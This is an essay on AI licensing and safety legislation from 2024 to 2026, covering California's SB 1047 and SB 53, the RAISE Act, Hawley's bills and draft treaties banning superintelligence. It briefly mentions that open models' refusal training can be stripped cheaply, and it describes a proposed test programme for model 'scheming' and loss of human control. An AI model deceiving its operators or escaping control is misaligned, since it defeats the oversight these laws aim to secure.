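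A company planning a $200 million training run, for example, would first have to protect the model against theft, make sure it could promptly shut down the training and every copy it controlled, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would describe the company's tests and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. The company would publish a redacted copy and show the state's attorney general the full version on request.

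After training, the company would have to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the company could not release the model or use it for anything except training, testing and legal compliance. From 2026, an outside auditor would check the company every year. A senior executive would sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have 72 hours to report incidents such as the theft of a model's weights. Cloud providers with very large clusters would have to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

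If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For the $200 million run, the maximum would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The attorney general could also sue for damages, which would be far larger than the fine after a catastrophe.

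### What the amendments removed

The bill had been much stricter when the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) considered it in April. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability. A developer that could do so certified this under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. The certificate went to the Frontier Model Division, a new state body that would also issue safety standards.

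The Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* objected that companies would have to certify a model's safety before testing it. This objection was fair about the certificate but misleading about the bill as a whole, because a company that could not certify its model could still train it under safeguards and test it afterwards. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed removing the exemption for certified models.

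Wiener made his largest concessions on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the groups that sponsored the bill, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| | March 2024 | June 2024 | As passed in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | The same, with a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning |
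| Standard of safety | "Reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities, or adopt safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Outside check | State accredits private certifiers | Auditor's certificate before use, from 2028 | Annual audit, from 2026 |
| State body | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Existing agency with a nine-member board |
| False statements | Perjury | Perjury | Ordinary law on false documents |
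| Fines | Possible before any harm | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |

The AI company Anthropic had asked for several of these changes. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argued that removing the perjury provision mattered little, since prosecutors rarely charge perjury and juries convict even less often. It described the change to enforcement as much more serious, because the attorney general could no longer punish a company for careless safety practices until harm had happened or was imminent. The attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction, but California law requires a threat of irreparable injury.

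### Why it was not a licensing law

Under SB 1047, a company would write its own protocol, run its own tests and decide whether the remaining risk was reasonable. It would not need government approval for a model, but the state could challenge its decision in court. The Assembly committee said, correctly, that the bill did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime", though the committee's own version came fairly close to one. From 2028, that version would have required a developer to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before using a model, so a private firm could in effect have refused permission. The August amendments left only an annual audit, which could not block a release.

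Opponents nevertheless used many of the arguments they had used against licences. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, promoted the claim that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Brookings pointed out that perjury means stating something you know to be false, so an honest mistake would not qualify. Others said developers would have to guarantee that every possible use of their model was safe, but under the bill's text at the time, "reasonable assurance" did not mean full certainty.

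Some complaints had more substance. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, because developers cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The June text did require developers to be able to shut down "a covered model", without limiting this to copies they controlled. The August amendments corrected this.

The vagueness of "reasonable care" was harder to correct. Brookings noted that courts have centuries of experience with the phrase and that existing negligence law already applied it to AI developers, but courts have never applied it to a model that helped make a weapon. SB 1047 therefore offered a careful company less certainty than a licence would. A licensing authority tells an applicant whether it has done enough, whereas under SB 1047 the company might not find out until it was in court after a disaster.

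### Who supported it and who fought it

The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, before most of the lobbying. By August, more than 130 start-up founders had signed a letter with Y Combinator warning that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech", as LAist reported. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would stifle open-source AI. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that no large technology company publicly supported it. IBM opposed it outright, Google opposed it unless Wiener amended it, and Meta had "concerns".

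OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, fifteen months after Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. The company argued that Congress, not individual states, should regulate frontier models. According to Fortune, Wiener replied that he would support a federal law but that Congress had been slow to regulate technology. The companies' opposition counts against the 2023 suspicion that the biggest developers were using safety rules to keep out competitors, at least for this bill.

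Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, whose AI company it would probably have covered. Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, though Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that the company still disliked the state's power to set binding rules for auditors.

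The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the amendments by 30 to 9 the next day. Although the concessions had won over Anthropic, eight more senators voted against the weaker bill than had voted against the stronger one in May.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The legislature did not attempt an override, which would have needed a two-thirds vote in each chamber, including 54 votes in the Assembly.

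In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom rejected two of the opponents' main arguments. He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve", and he said California might well need its own law if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He vetoed the bill because he objected to how it chose which models to regulate.

Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He was right that compute is a crude measure of danger. Biden's order had a much lower compute threshold for biological models, and SB 1047 had nothing similar. But this is a reason to add smaller, specialised models to the bill, and it doesn't justify leaving the largest ones unregulated.

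Newsom also objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This misdescribes the bill's duties, which applied to the model as a whole. A company would have to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon, but would not have to justify each customer who used it to edit emails.

The two complaints are consistent if Newsom wanted to regulate particular uses of AI, as IBM had urged in 2023. He did criticise the bill for ignoring whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Regulating uses works well for hiring or lending, where the user is an identifiable company with a known purpose, but badly for the harms in SB 1047, because a terrorist who asks a chatbot about pathogens will not disclose why.

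Newsom's best argument was that rules should be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. In 2024 nobody had reliable tests for the most serious dangers. But companies held much of the relevant evidence, and SB 1047 would have made them record their tests and report incidents. Newsom also praised the guidance that the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was developing, but the bill already required developers to consider that guidance and the state to keep its own guidance and audit rules consistent with it.

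Newsom noted near the top of his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but the message cannot show how much the lobbying influenced him. On the day of the veto, he announced that he had enlisted AI experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act followed in 2025, both centred on published safety plans.

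### Three proposals that did require permission

Other proposals that spring called for real licences and even bans, but they got much less far. The most drastic came from Gladstone AI, a small company that the US State Department had commissioned to study the dangers of advanced AI. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) presented an action plan based on conversations with more than 200 people, including staff of the leading AI companies.

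TIME reported in March that the plan called for Congress to ban training any model with more than a certain amount of computing power. Below that ceiling, developers of large models would still need the government's permission to train and release them. A new federal agency would set the limits, and the plan suggested that the ceiling might be just above the computing power used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. A ceiling at that level would probably have outlawed Grok 3 within a year. The plan also urged Congress to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences.

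The State Department did not adopt the plan, and its first page says it does not represent the government's views. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to accept a ban on models above a compute threshold. Gladstone was asking Congress to cap models at about the size of those already on sale, none of which had caused a disaster.

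The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, turned part of this programme into legal text in its *Model Legislation*, published on 9 April 2024. It included permits, monitoring of AI hardware, stricter liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. It sorted AI systems into tiers of concern. Developers of systems in the lowest tier would have no special duties, while those in the upper tiers would need a permit. A fast-track procedure would let narrow products, such as fraud detectors, avoid the full process.

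No member of Congress introduced the draft, and *Politico Pro* reported on the day of publication that it had no sponsors. Its emergency powers were easy to criticise. One writer in the libertarian magazine *Reason* said they could last six months, and Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's director, replied that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. Even with that useful correction, the Center was still defending emergency powers over an industry that had not had an emergency. The successor bill it published in April 2025 emphasised testing requirements.

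The third proposal came from four senators: the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King. On 16 April 2024 they sent the Senate's leaders a framework for preventing biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear attacks with AI. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Reed's office, described it as covering hardware, development and deployment. Sellers of large amounts of computing power would have to know their customers, developers would have to notify the government of large training runs, and nobody could release a frontier model without a licence.

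The licences would come in tiers. A low-risk model might be licensed for open release, while a more dangerous one might be available only to vetted customers. Officials would consider only the four kinds of attack, not problems such as bias or misinformation. The senators' licence is therefore narrower than the one in *Certified Safe* and much easier to defend under American free-speech law.

In May the bipartisan group of senators the letter was addressed to published a plan for AI that largely left out extreme risks and left the details to committees. Romney complained to Roll Call (2024) that the US had still not acted to restrict dangerous uses. In December he and his colleagues, joined by the Democrat Maggie Hassan, introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill lapsed without a committee vote when the Congress ended about two weeks later,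 and Romney retired. It failed mainly for lack of time and priority.

### Should developers publish their weights?

The Gladstone plan, the senators' framework and SB 1047 all raised the question of open-weight models. Those who want restrictions point out that a developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, and that anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Brookings reported that people could do this to the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A safety test of the original model therefore reveals little about the versions criminals would use.

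Supporters of openness argue that published weights let small companies build products without depending on a few large ones. They also let academics study how models work and outsiders check a developer's claims. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to a technology company. Restrictions would sacrifice these benefits, and would achieve little if developers in other countries kept publishing.

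Both arguments depend on how much an open model adds to what a criminal could already do with a search engine or a closed chatbot. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, used this "marginal risk" as its test when Biden asked it to study the question. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to collect evidence, develop benchmarks and keep the option of restricting them later.

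By the time officials find that a published model is dangerous, it is too late to restrict it. They can get an earlier warning by monitoring closed models. If the best closed models gain a dangerous ability a year before open ones do, the government has a year to respond. The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* notes that the NTIA therefore told officials to measure this lag.

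Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different measure, it estimated that the average gap was about three months. That is too short for Congress to pass a law, though an agency that already had the power could act in that time.

Evidence about the danger itself has been more reassuring. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, to see what an attacker might achieve. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company did not rate as highly dangerous in either field. This is the right kind of test because it measures the altered model instead of the unaltered one. But OpenAI had an interest in the result, and the finding applies only to that generation of models.

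Researchers have also made some progress on safeguards that are harder to remove. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data, so that it never learned the material. The model resisted later training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, far more than earlier safeguards could withstand. It could still use dangerous information included in a question, so an attacker with the right documents would get around the protection. The NTIA's advice was reasonable for the models of 2024, but if officials don't do the monitoring it depended on, it becomes riskier as models improve.

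### India's two-week permission rule

India briefly demanded more than SB 1047 did, with almost no debate. On 1 March 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users any "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI model. A journalist had recently asked Google's Gemini whether the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist, and the answer had angered the government. The Internet Governance Project (2024) linked the advisory to this episode and to the coming national elections.

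The ministry did not define "under-tested" or "unreliable". Every chatbot sometimes makes things up, so a cautious company could conclude that the rule covered all of them. Aravind Srinivas, the head of the AI search company Perplexity, called the rule a "bad move by India". Within days a minister said it was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups, but the text did not exempt start-ups.

On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that let platforms offer an under-tested model without permission as long as they labelled its output as possibly unreliable. Platforms also no longer had to report to the ministry on their compliance. The two texts were otherwise similar, according to MyIndMakers' *Indian government withdraws advisory mandating approval for new AI products*. Platforms still had to warn users about errors and comply immediately.

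The law firm AZB & Partners, in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), presumed that the ministry dropped the requirement in response to industry's concerns, while JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* attributed the revision to ambiguities in the first version. Both explanations are plausible, and much of industry's case rested on the ambiguity. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, saw the reversal as a sign of the government's agility.

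The rule was also easy to abandon. The ministry presented the advisory as guidance on platforms' existing duties under India's internet rules, which contained no permission requirement for AI models, so a court might well have refused to enforce it. Unlike China's regulator, which had published tests and a filing procedure for chatbots, India's ministry had published neither, so a company that wanted to obey would not have known what to submit or prove.

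## 2025: the turn against prior approval

India's ministry dropped its permission rule in two weeks. The United States had no such rule, but during 2025 most of the Americans who had argued for one stopped supporting the idea.

Three days after revoking Biden's executive order, Trump signed a short one of his own. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write a plan for doing so.

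Vice President JD Vance explained the policy to other governments at a summit in Paris on 11 February. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He also said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, according to the Spectator's transcript of the speech, *Read*. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*). Britain also declined, but it complained that there was too little about national security in the text.

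Vance's best argument was about regulatory capture. He said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, the government should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Altman's critics had said much the same in 2023. The question applies equally when incumbents ask for fewer rules, as several did three months later.

### DeepSeek's model and the race with China

On 20 January, the day Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before answering. It competed with the best American models and cost less. A week later, American shares lost more than $1 trillion in a day, and Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries" (Meyer, 2025). Adam Thierer, a long-standing opponent of AI licensing, told a House committee that it was an "AI Sputnik moment" (Thierer, 2025), a reference to the Soviet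 satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 showed that revoking Biden's order was right, according to FGS Global (2025). That doesn't follow, because Biden's order had required American developers to file reports, and nobody has shown that the reports slowed them down. The companies DeepSeek caught up with needed no licence to train or release anything. DeepSeek had to meet China's registration requirements before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public.

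R1 did strengthen the argument that delay does more harm when a rival is close behind. At a Senate hearing in May, Senator Eric Schmitt said China was perhaps two to six months behind in language models. A 60-day review, the time Congress gave the drug regulator in 1938, would use up a third of a six-month lead and all of a two-month one. If a company could train its next model during the review, the delays would not add up from one model to the next. A licence to train is riskier because it could delay every generation of models in turn.

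The NOTUS article *China's DeepSeek AI Is Freaking Out Lawmakers* reported that members of both parties were alarmed but could not agree on a response. They did agree that America was in a race, and few politicians wanted to propose a rule that sounded like it would slow the country down.

### Altman's two answers

In May 2023 Senator Lindsey Graham had asked Altman whether tools like his should need a licence. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman replied, according to the U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic" about a new agency.

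On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be to the race for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, agreed that pre-approval would "really slow innovation", although his company had proposed licences for models and data centres two years earlier. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, then said he didn't think anybody on his side was proposing European-style approval.

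Cruz had asked a loaded question. He described SB 1047 as a registration scheme that was "overwhelmingly defeated", but the bill required no approval and passed both chambers before Newsom vetoed it. The EU doesn't license chatbots either. Altman could have rejected Cruz's description and still defended the agency he had wanted in 2023, but he didn't mention the agency. He spoke mostly about other things, such as limits on training data and the difficulty of building data centres. When another senator asked whether the federal standards body, NIST, needed to set standards for AI, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

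He still supported some regulation, telling Schatz that "some policy is good" and that self-regulation was not enough. He also said outside testers find problems that OpenAI misses, though he was answering a question about voluntary tests.

### Why Altman changed his position

The evidence is strongest for commercial interest. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres. At the hearing, Altman asked for quicker permits and more electricity. ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users, so a delayed release would cost OpenAI far more than in 2023. Altman said it had become an in-joke at the company that new products were "not available in the EU".

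OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, before Trump's election and before R1, so neither can have started the shift. It said then that it preferred federal rules, but Altman did not ask for them when he testified before Congress nine months later. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's guess that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". By 2025, business interests and politics both favored the shift, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

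Competition with China explains less of the shift than Altman's testimony suggests. He told Cruz that America's lead over China was "not a huge amount of time". But Graham had already raised Chinese AI research in 2023, and Altman answered then that the world needed some set of controls with "global effect". DeepSeek's R1 made an old concern more urgent, which explains the Senate's shift better than Altman's.

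Altman hinted that he distrusted legislators. He said that as he had "learned more about how the world works," he had become more afraid that regulation could go too far. He may have been sincere, but his 2023 threat to leave the EU suggests he already had that fear while he supported licences.

The least supported explanation is that he thought the danger had shrunk. In February 2025 OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, the kind of danger licensing was meant to address. Two years of heavy use without a catastrophe had shown that the models of 2023 were safer than some people feared, but had not shown the same about the models OpenAI was about to build.

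### The ten-year moratorium on state laws

With licensing out of favour in Washington, some Republicans also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. On 22 May the House passed Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI models or automated decisions. This would have been pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, but without federal rules to replace them.

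Supporters argued that companies, especially start-ups, could not cope with 50 different sets of rules. Michael Intrator, who runs the cloud company CoreWeave, had complained to Cruz's committee about a "patchwork of regulatory overlays". The complaint is reasonable, but it supports a single national standard, which the House had not written.

The opponents had little else in common. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected that the clause would leave people unprotected, and 17 Republican governors defended their states' right to make their own laws. Child-safety groups feared losing rules on chatbots and fake sexual images, and Tennessee had a 2024 law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for a federal transparency rule. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican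 who had voted for the budget bill, said she hadn't known the clause was in it and would have voted no if she had.

Senate rules restrict budget bills to matters of money, so Cruz turned the moratorium into a condition for receiving federal broadband funds. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and performers' likenesses. She abandoned the deal a day later, saying it would still let technology companies exploit children. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it.

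That result exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had collapsed and he knew he would lose. The House vote is also a poor measure of support, because members were voting on taxes and health care.

In the autumn, House Republican leaders tried to put a similar measure into the annual defence bill, and Trump publicly backed them. Many of the same governors, attorneys general and child-safety campaigners objected, as did Democrats whose votes the bill needed. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the measure would not be in the bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not cancel those laws by itself.

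Congress had therefore refused both to license AI developers and to free them from state law, and two states filled some of the gap.

### Disclosure instead of permission

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed another bill by Scott Wiener, SB 53. In June, a group of experts Newsom had enlisted after the veto had recommended transparency and incident reporting. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had campaigned against SB 1047.

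New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have forbidden a company to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to remove the prohibition and bring the rest close to California's law.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) |
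|---|---|---|---|
| Who must write a safety plan | Developers of models over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models over 10^26 operations, with revenue over $500 million a year | As SB 53 |
| Publishing the plan | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions |
| Model with an unreasonable risk | May not be released | No prohibition; developer publishes a summary of its risk assessment | As SB 53 |
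| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | None | None |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected | No special protection |
| Cloud providers | Must identify very large customers | None | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

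The most important loss from SB 1047 is the rule against releasing a dangerous model. Under SB 53, a company can publish an assessment that finds a serious risk and release the model anyway, unless its own safety plan forbids this. Because of the revenue test, a start-up that raised billions of dollars and trained a frontier model would not have to write a plan if it sold nothing. SB 53 also defines incidents more narrowly. SB 1047 would have made a company report the theft of a model's weights, but SB 53 requires this only if the theft leads to death or injury, when the report is too late to help prevent the harm.

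SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047 in one respect. California can fine a company for breaking its own published plan, or for lying about it, without waiting for harm or an imminent threat. But a $1 million fine is small for a company with revenue over $500 million.

SB 53 has the same compute threshold as SB 1047 and applies in full to fewer companies, so Newsom's objection to covering only the largest models cannot have been decisive. SB 53's lighter duties, and the weaker opposition they attracted, better explain why he signed it. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

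### Two bills from Josh Hawley

Some senators still wanted prohibitions. On 29 January 2025, nine days after R1's release, Josh Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would ban imports of Chinese AI technology, exports of American AI technology to China, and joint research between the two countries. Senator Hawley's office said in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* that the bill would also ban American investment in Chinese AI.

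The definitions are very broad. "Artificial intelligence" includes any software that uses computation to help make a decision, which could cover a spreadsheet, and the forbidden partners include every university in China. An American professor who wrote a machine-learning paper with a colleague in Beijing could be fined up to $1 million and lose any federal grant, and the professor's university could be fined up to $100 million. Anyone who wilfully imported Chinese AI, perhaps by downloading R1, could go to prison under export-control law.

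Gupta and Reddie (2025) argued in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill would damage American AI more than it protected it. DeepSeek, for example, had published its R1 model and a description of how it worked, and a ban on imports would have stopped Americans from learning from it while everyone else did. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) lists no co-sponsor and no action since the bill went to the Judiciary Committee.

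Hawley introduced his second bill with Richard Blumenthal on 29 September, the day Newsom signed SB 53. Their 2023 framework had proposed a licensing body. The new bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), proposes a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and weights on request. Those that released a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

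The department would test for loss of human control, use as a weapon, and "scheming", meaning attempts by a model to deceive its operators. Within 360 days it would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements and monitoring of AI hardware. It would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

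The bill stops short of a licence because it forbids release only if the developer fails to cooperate. A company could cooperate fully, fail every test and still release the model. But the bill sets no deadline for the tests and doesn't define when a developer has done enough. An energy secretary who disliked a model could keep asking for more material, leaving the developer to release it at its own risk. Testing first and deciding about licences later is still a sensible answer to the strongest objection of 2023, the lack of reliable tests.

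The bill went to the Commerce Committee, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) records no action since then. Low priority may not be the only reason, because Cruz, who controlled the agenda as the committee's chairman, had spent the spring campaigning against prior approval. The proposal reappeared in March 2026 in a much longer draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office, which included a title with the same headings on compulsory participation, penalties and an evaluation programme.

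## 2025 and 2026: treaties to prohibit superintelligence

Hawley and Blumenthal wanted officials to test the most powerful models first and decide about licences later. Three weeks after they introduced their bill, a group of scientists and public figures asked governments to start with a ban. The Future of Life Institute's 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports building it. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that greatly outperforms everyone at nearly every mental task.

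The signatories had little in common besides their support for a ban. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Hinton, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The number of signatures later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The 2023 pause letter had 27,565 signatures after six weeks.

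The 2023 letter set a minimum length for the pause but no workable test for ending it. The 2025 statement makes lifting the ban depend on scientific agreement and public consent, but it doesn't specify who decides whether scientists agree or which public has to consent. A consensus that something "will be done safely" would also be hard to reach about a machine nobody has built, so opponents can fairly say that the ban might never end. Supporters would answer that it shouldn't end if scientists never agree.

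### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

The next month, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 15-article draft of the legal text that such a ban might need. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. They admit that no government is ready to sign the draft.

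Article I forbids countries from developing superintelligence or allowing activities that materially advance towards it. Article III puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. The council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections.

Article IV sets the main limits through a ban, a licence and a monitoring regime. It bans any training run above 10^24 operations. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must submit its code and data and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. (The commentary on this article says that such runs need only a report, which contradicts the text.) Below 10^22, anyone may train freely. A separate limit of 10^23 applies to post-training, which is further training of a finished model. Without this limit, people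 could keep improving the powerful open-weight models they already have.

Companies already train models with far more computation than these limits allow. GPT-4 took an estimated 2×10^25 operations, or 20 times the limit. A developer who repeated the earlier example's 58-day run on 10,000 H100s would have to stop before the end of the third day.

| Model | Released | Estimated training operations | Position under the draft |
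|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3×10^23 | Allowed if both governments approve |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3×10^24 | Three times the limit |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 5×10^24 | Five times the limit |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2×10^25 | 20 times the limit |
| Llama 3 (largest) | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | 38 times the limit |

MIRI's *Summary* estimates that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations. Under the proposed treaty, companies could keep selling those models under supervision but could not train them again. Gladstone AI's 2024 plan, which seemed hopeless to a Washington analyst, had suggested a looser limit, just above GPT-4.

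Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will get more out of the same compute. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the great powers to scrap warships they already had. The treaty is a good precedent for setting a cap below the existing level, but it did not last. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving, and the naval race resumed.

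### Chips, researchers and the right to leave

Under Article V, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that the 16 chips could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24, so a small unmonitored cluster could break the ban only very slowly. Article VI would track new chips from the factory. Article VII would bring in inspectors, cameras and power measurements, and if the inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

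Article VIII restricts research on more efficient training methods, training spread across many sites, better AI chips, and kinds of AI other than machine learning. Countries may not fund, teach or publish research on the banned topics. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal. Article IX lets officials interview researchers and keep track of where they live and work. Critics regard these powers as part of a surveillance state.

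A country can leave the treaty after 12 months' notice, but under Article XV it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters. If it then tries to build superintelligence, the remaining members may still act against it. The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in making AI do what people intend. This is more specific than the Statement on Superintelligence, but two governments would still have to agree to lift the restrictions.

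### The 2023 draft and ControlAI

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), proposed the same number, 10^24 operations, as a "moratorium threshold". It also proposed a "danger threshold" of 10^21, above which each country would regulate its own developers. Both thresholds would be reviewed in Geneva at least once a year. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, 10^24 operations in late 2025 achieve about what 9×10^24 did in late 2023, so MIRI's draft is looser than Miotti's.

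Miotti's text is also stricter on existing products. It bans possessing and using systems above the threshold as well as developing them, so it would have made GPT-4 illegal to run. But it contains few enforcement provisions. Countries would report their own chips, refer suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where both the US and China have a veto, and negotiate an inspection agency later. The text also does not restrict research.

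Miotti went on to lead ControlAI, a campaign group based in London. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published in TIME, urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot". ControlAI has lobbied British legislators individually and persuaded members of several parties to sign a public statement. The statement warns that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, but it calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems rather than a ban. The signatures are good evidence that concern has spread in Parliament, but much weaker evidence that Parliament would vote for a ban.

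### Would China refuse?

Opponents of a ban usually raise China. Some expect China to refuse any treaty, and others expect it to sign and then cheat.

A treaty that froze AI at its present level would benefit whichever country was behind, which gives China a strong reason to sign that the United States lacks. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They think a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. China might still refuse to sign if its leaders expect to overtake the United States or don't want American inspectors in their data centres. Taiwan is another difficulty, since its factories make most of the world's AI chips and China claims the island. Scher and colleagues propose to copy the existing nuclear inspection arrangement,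 which Taiwan accepts without belonging to the nuclear treaty.

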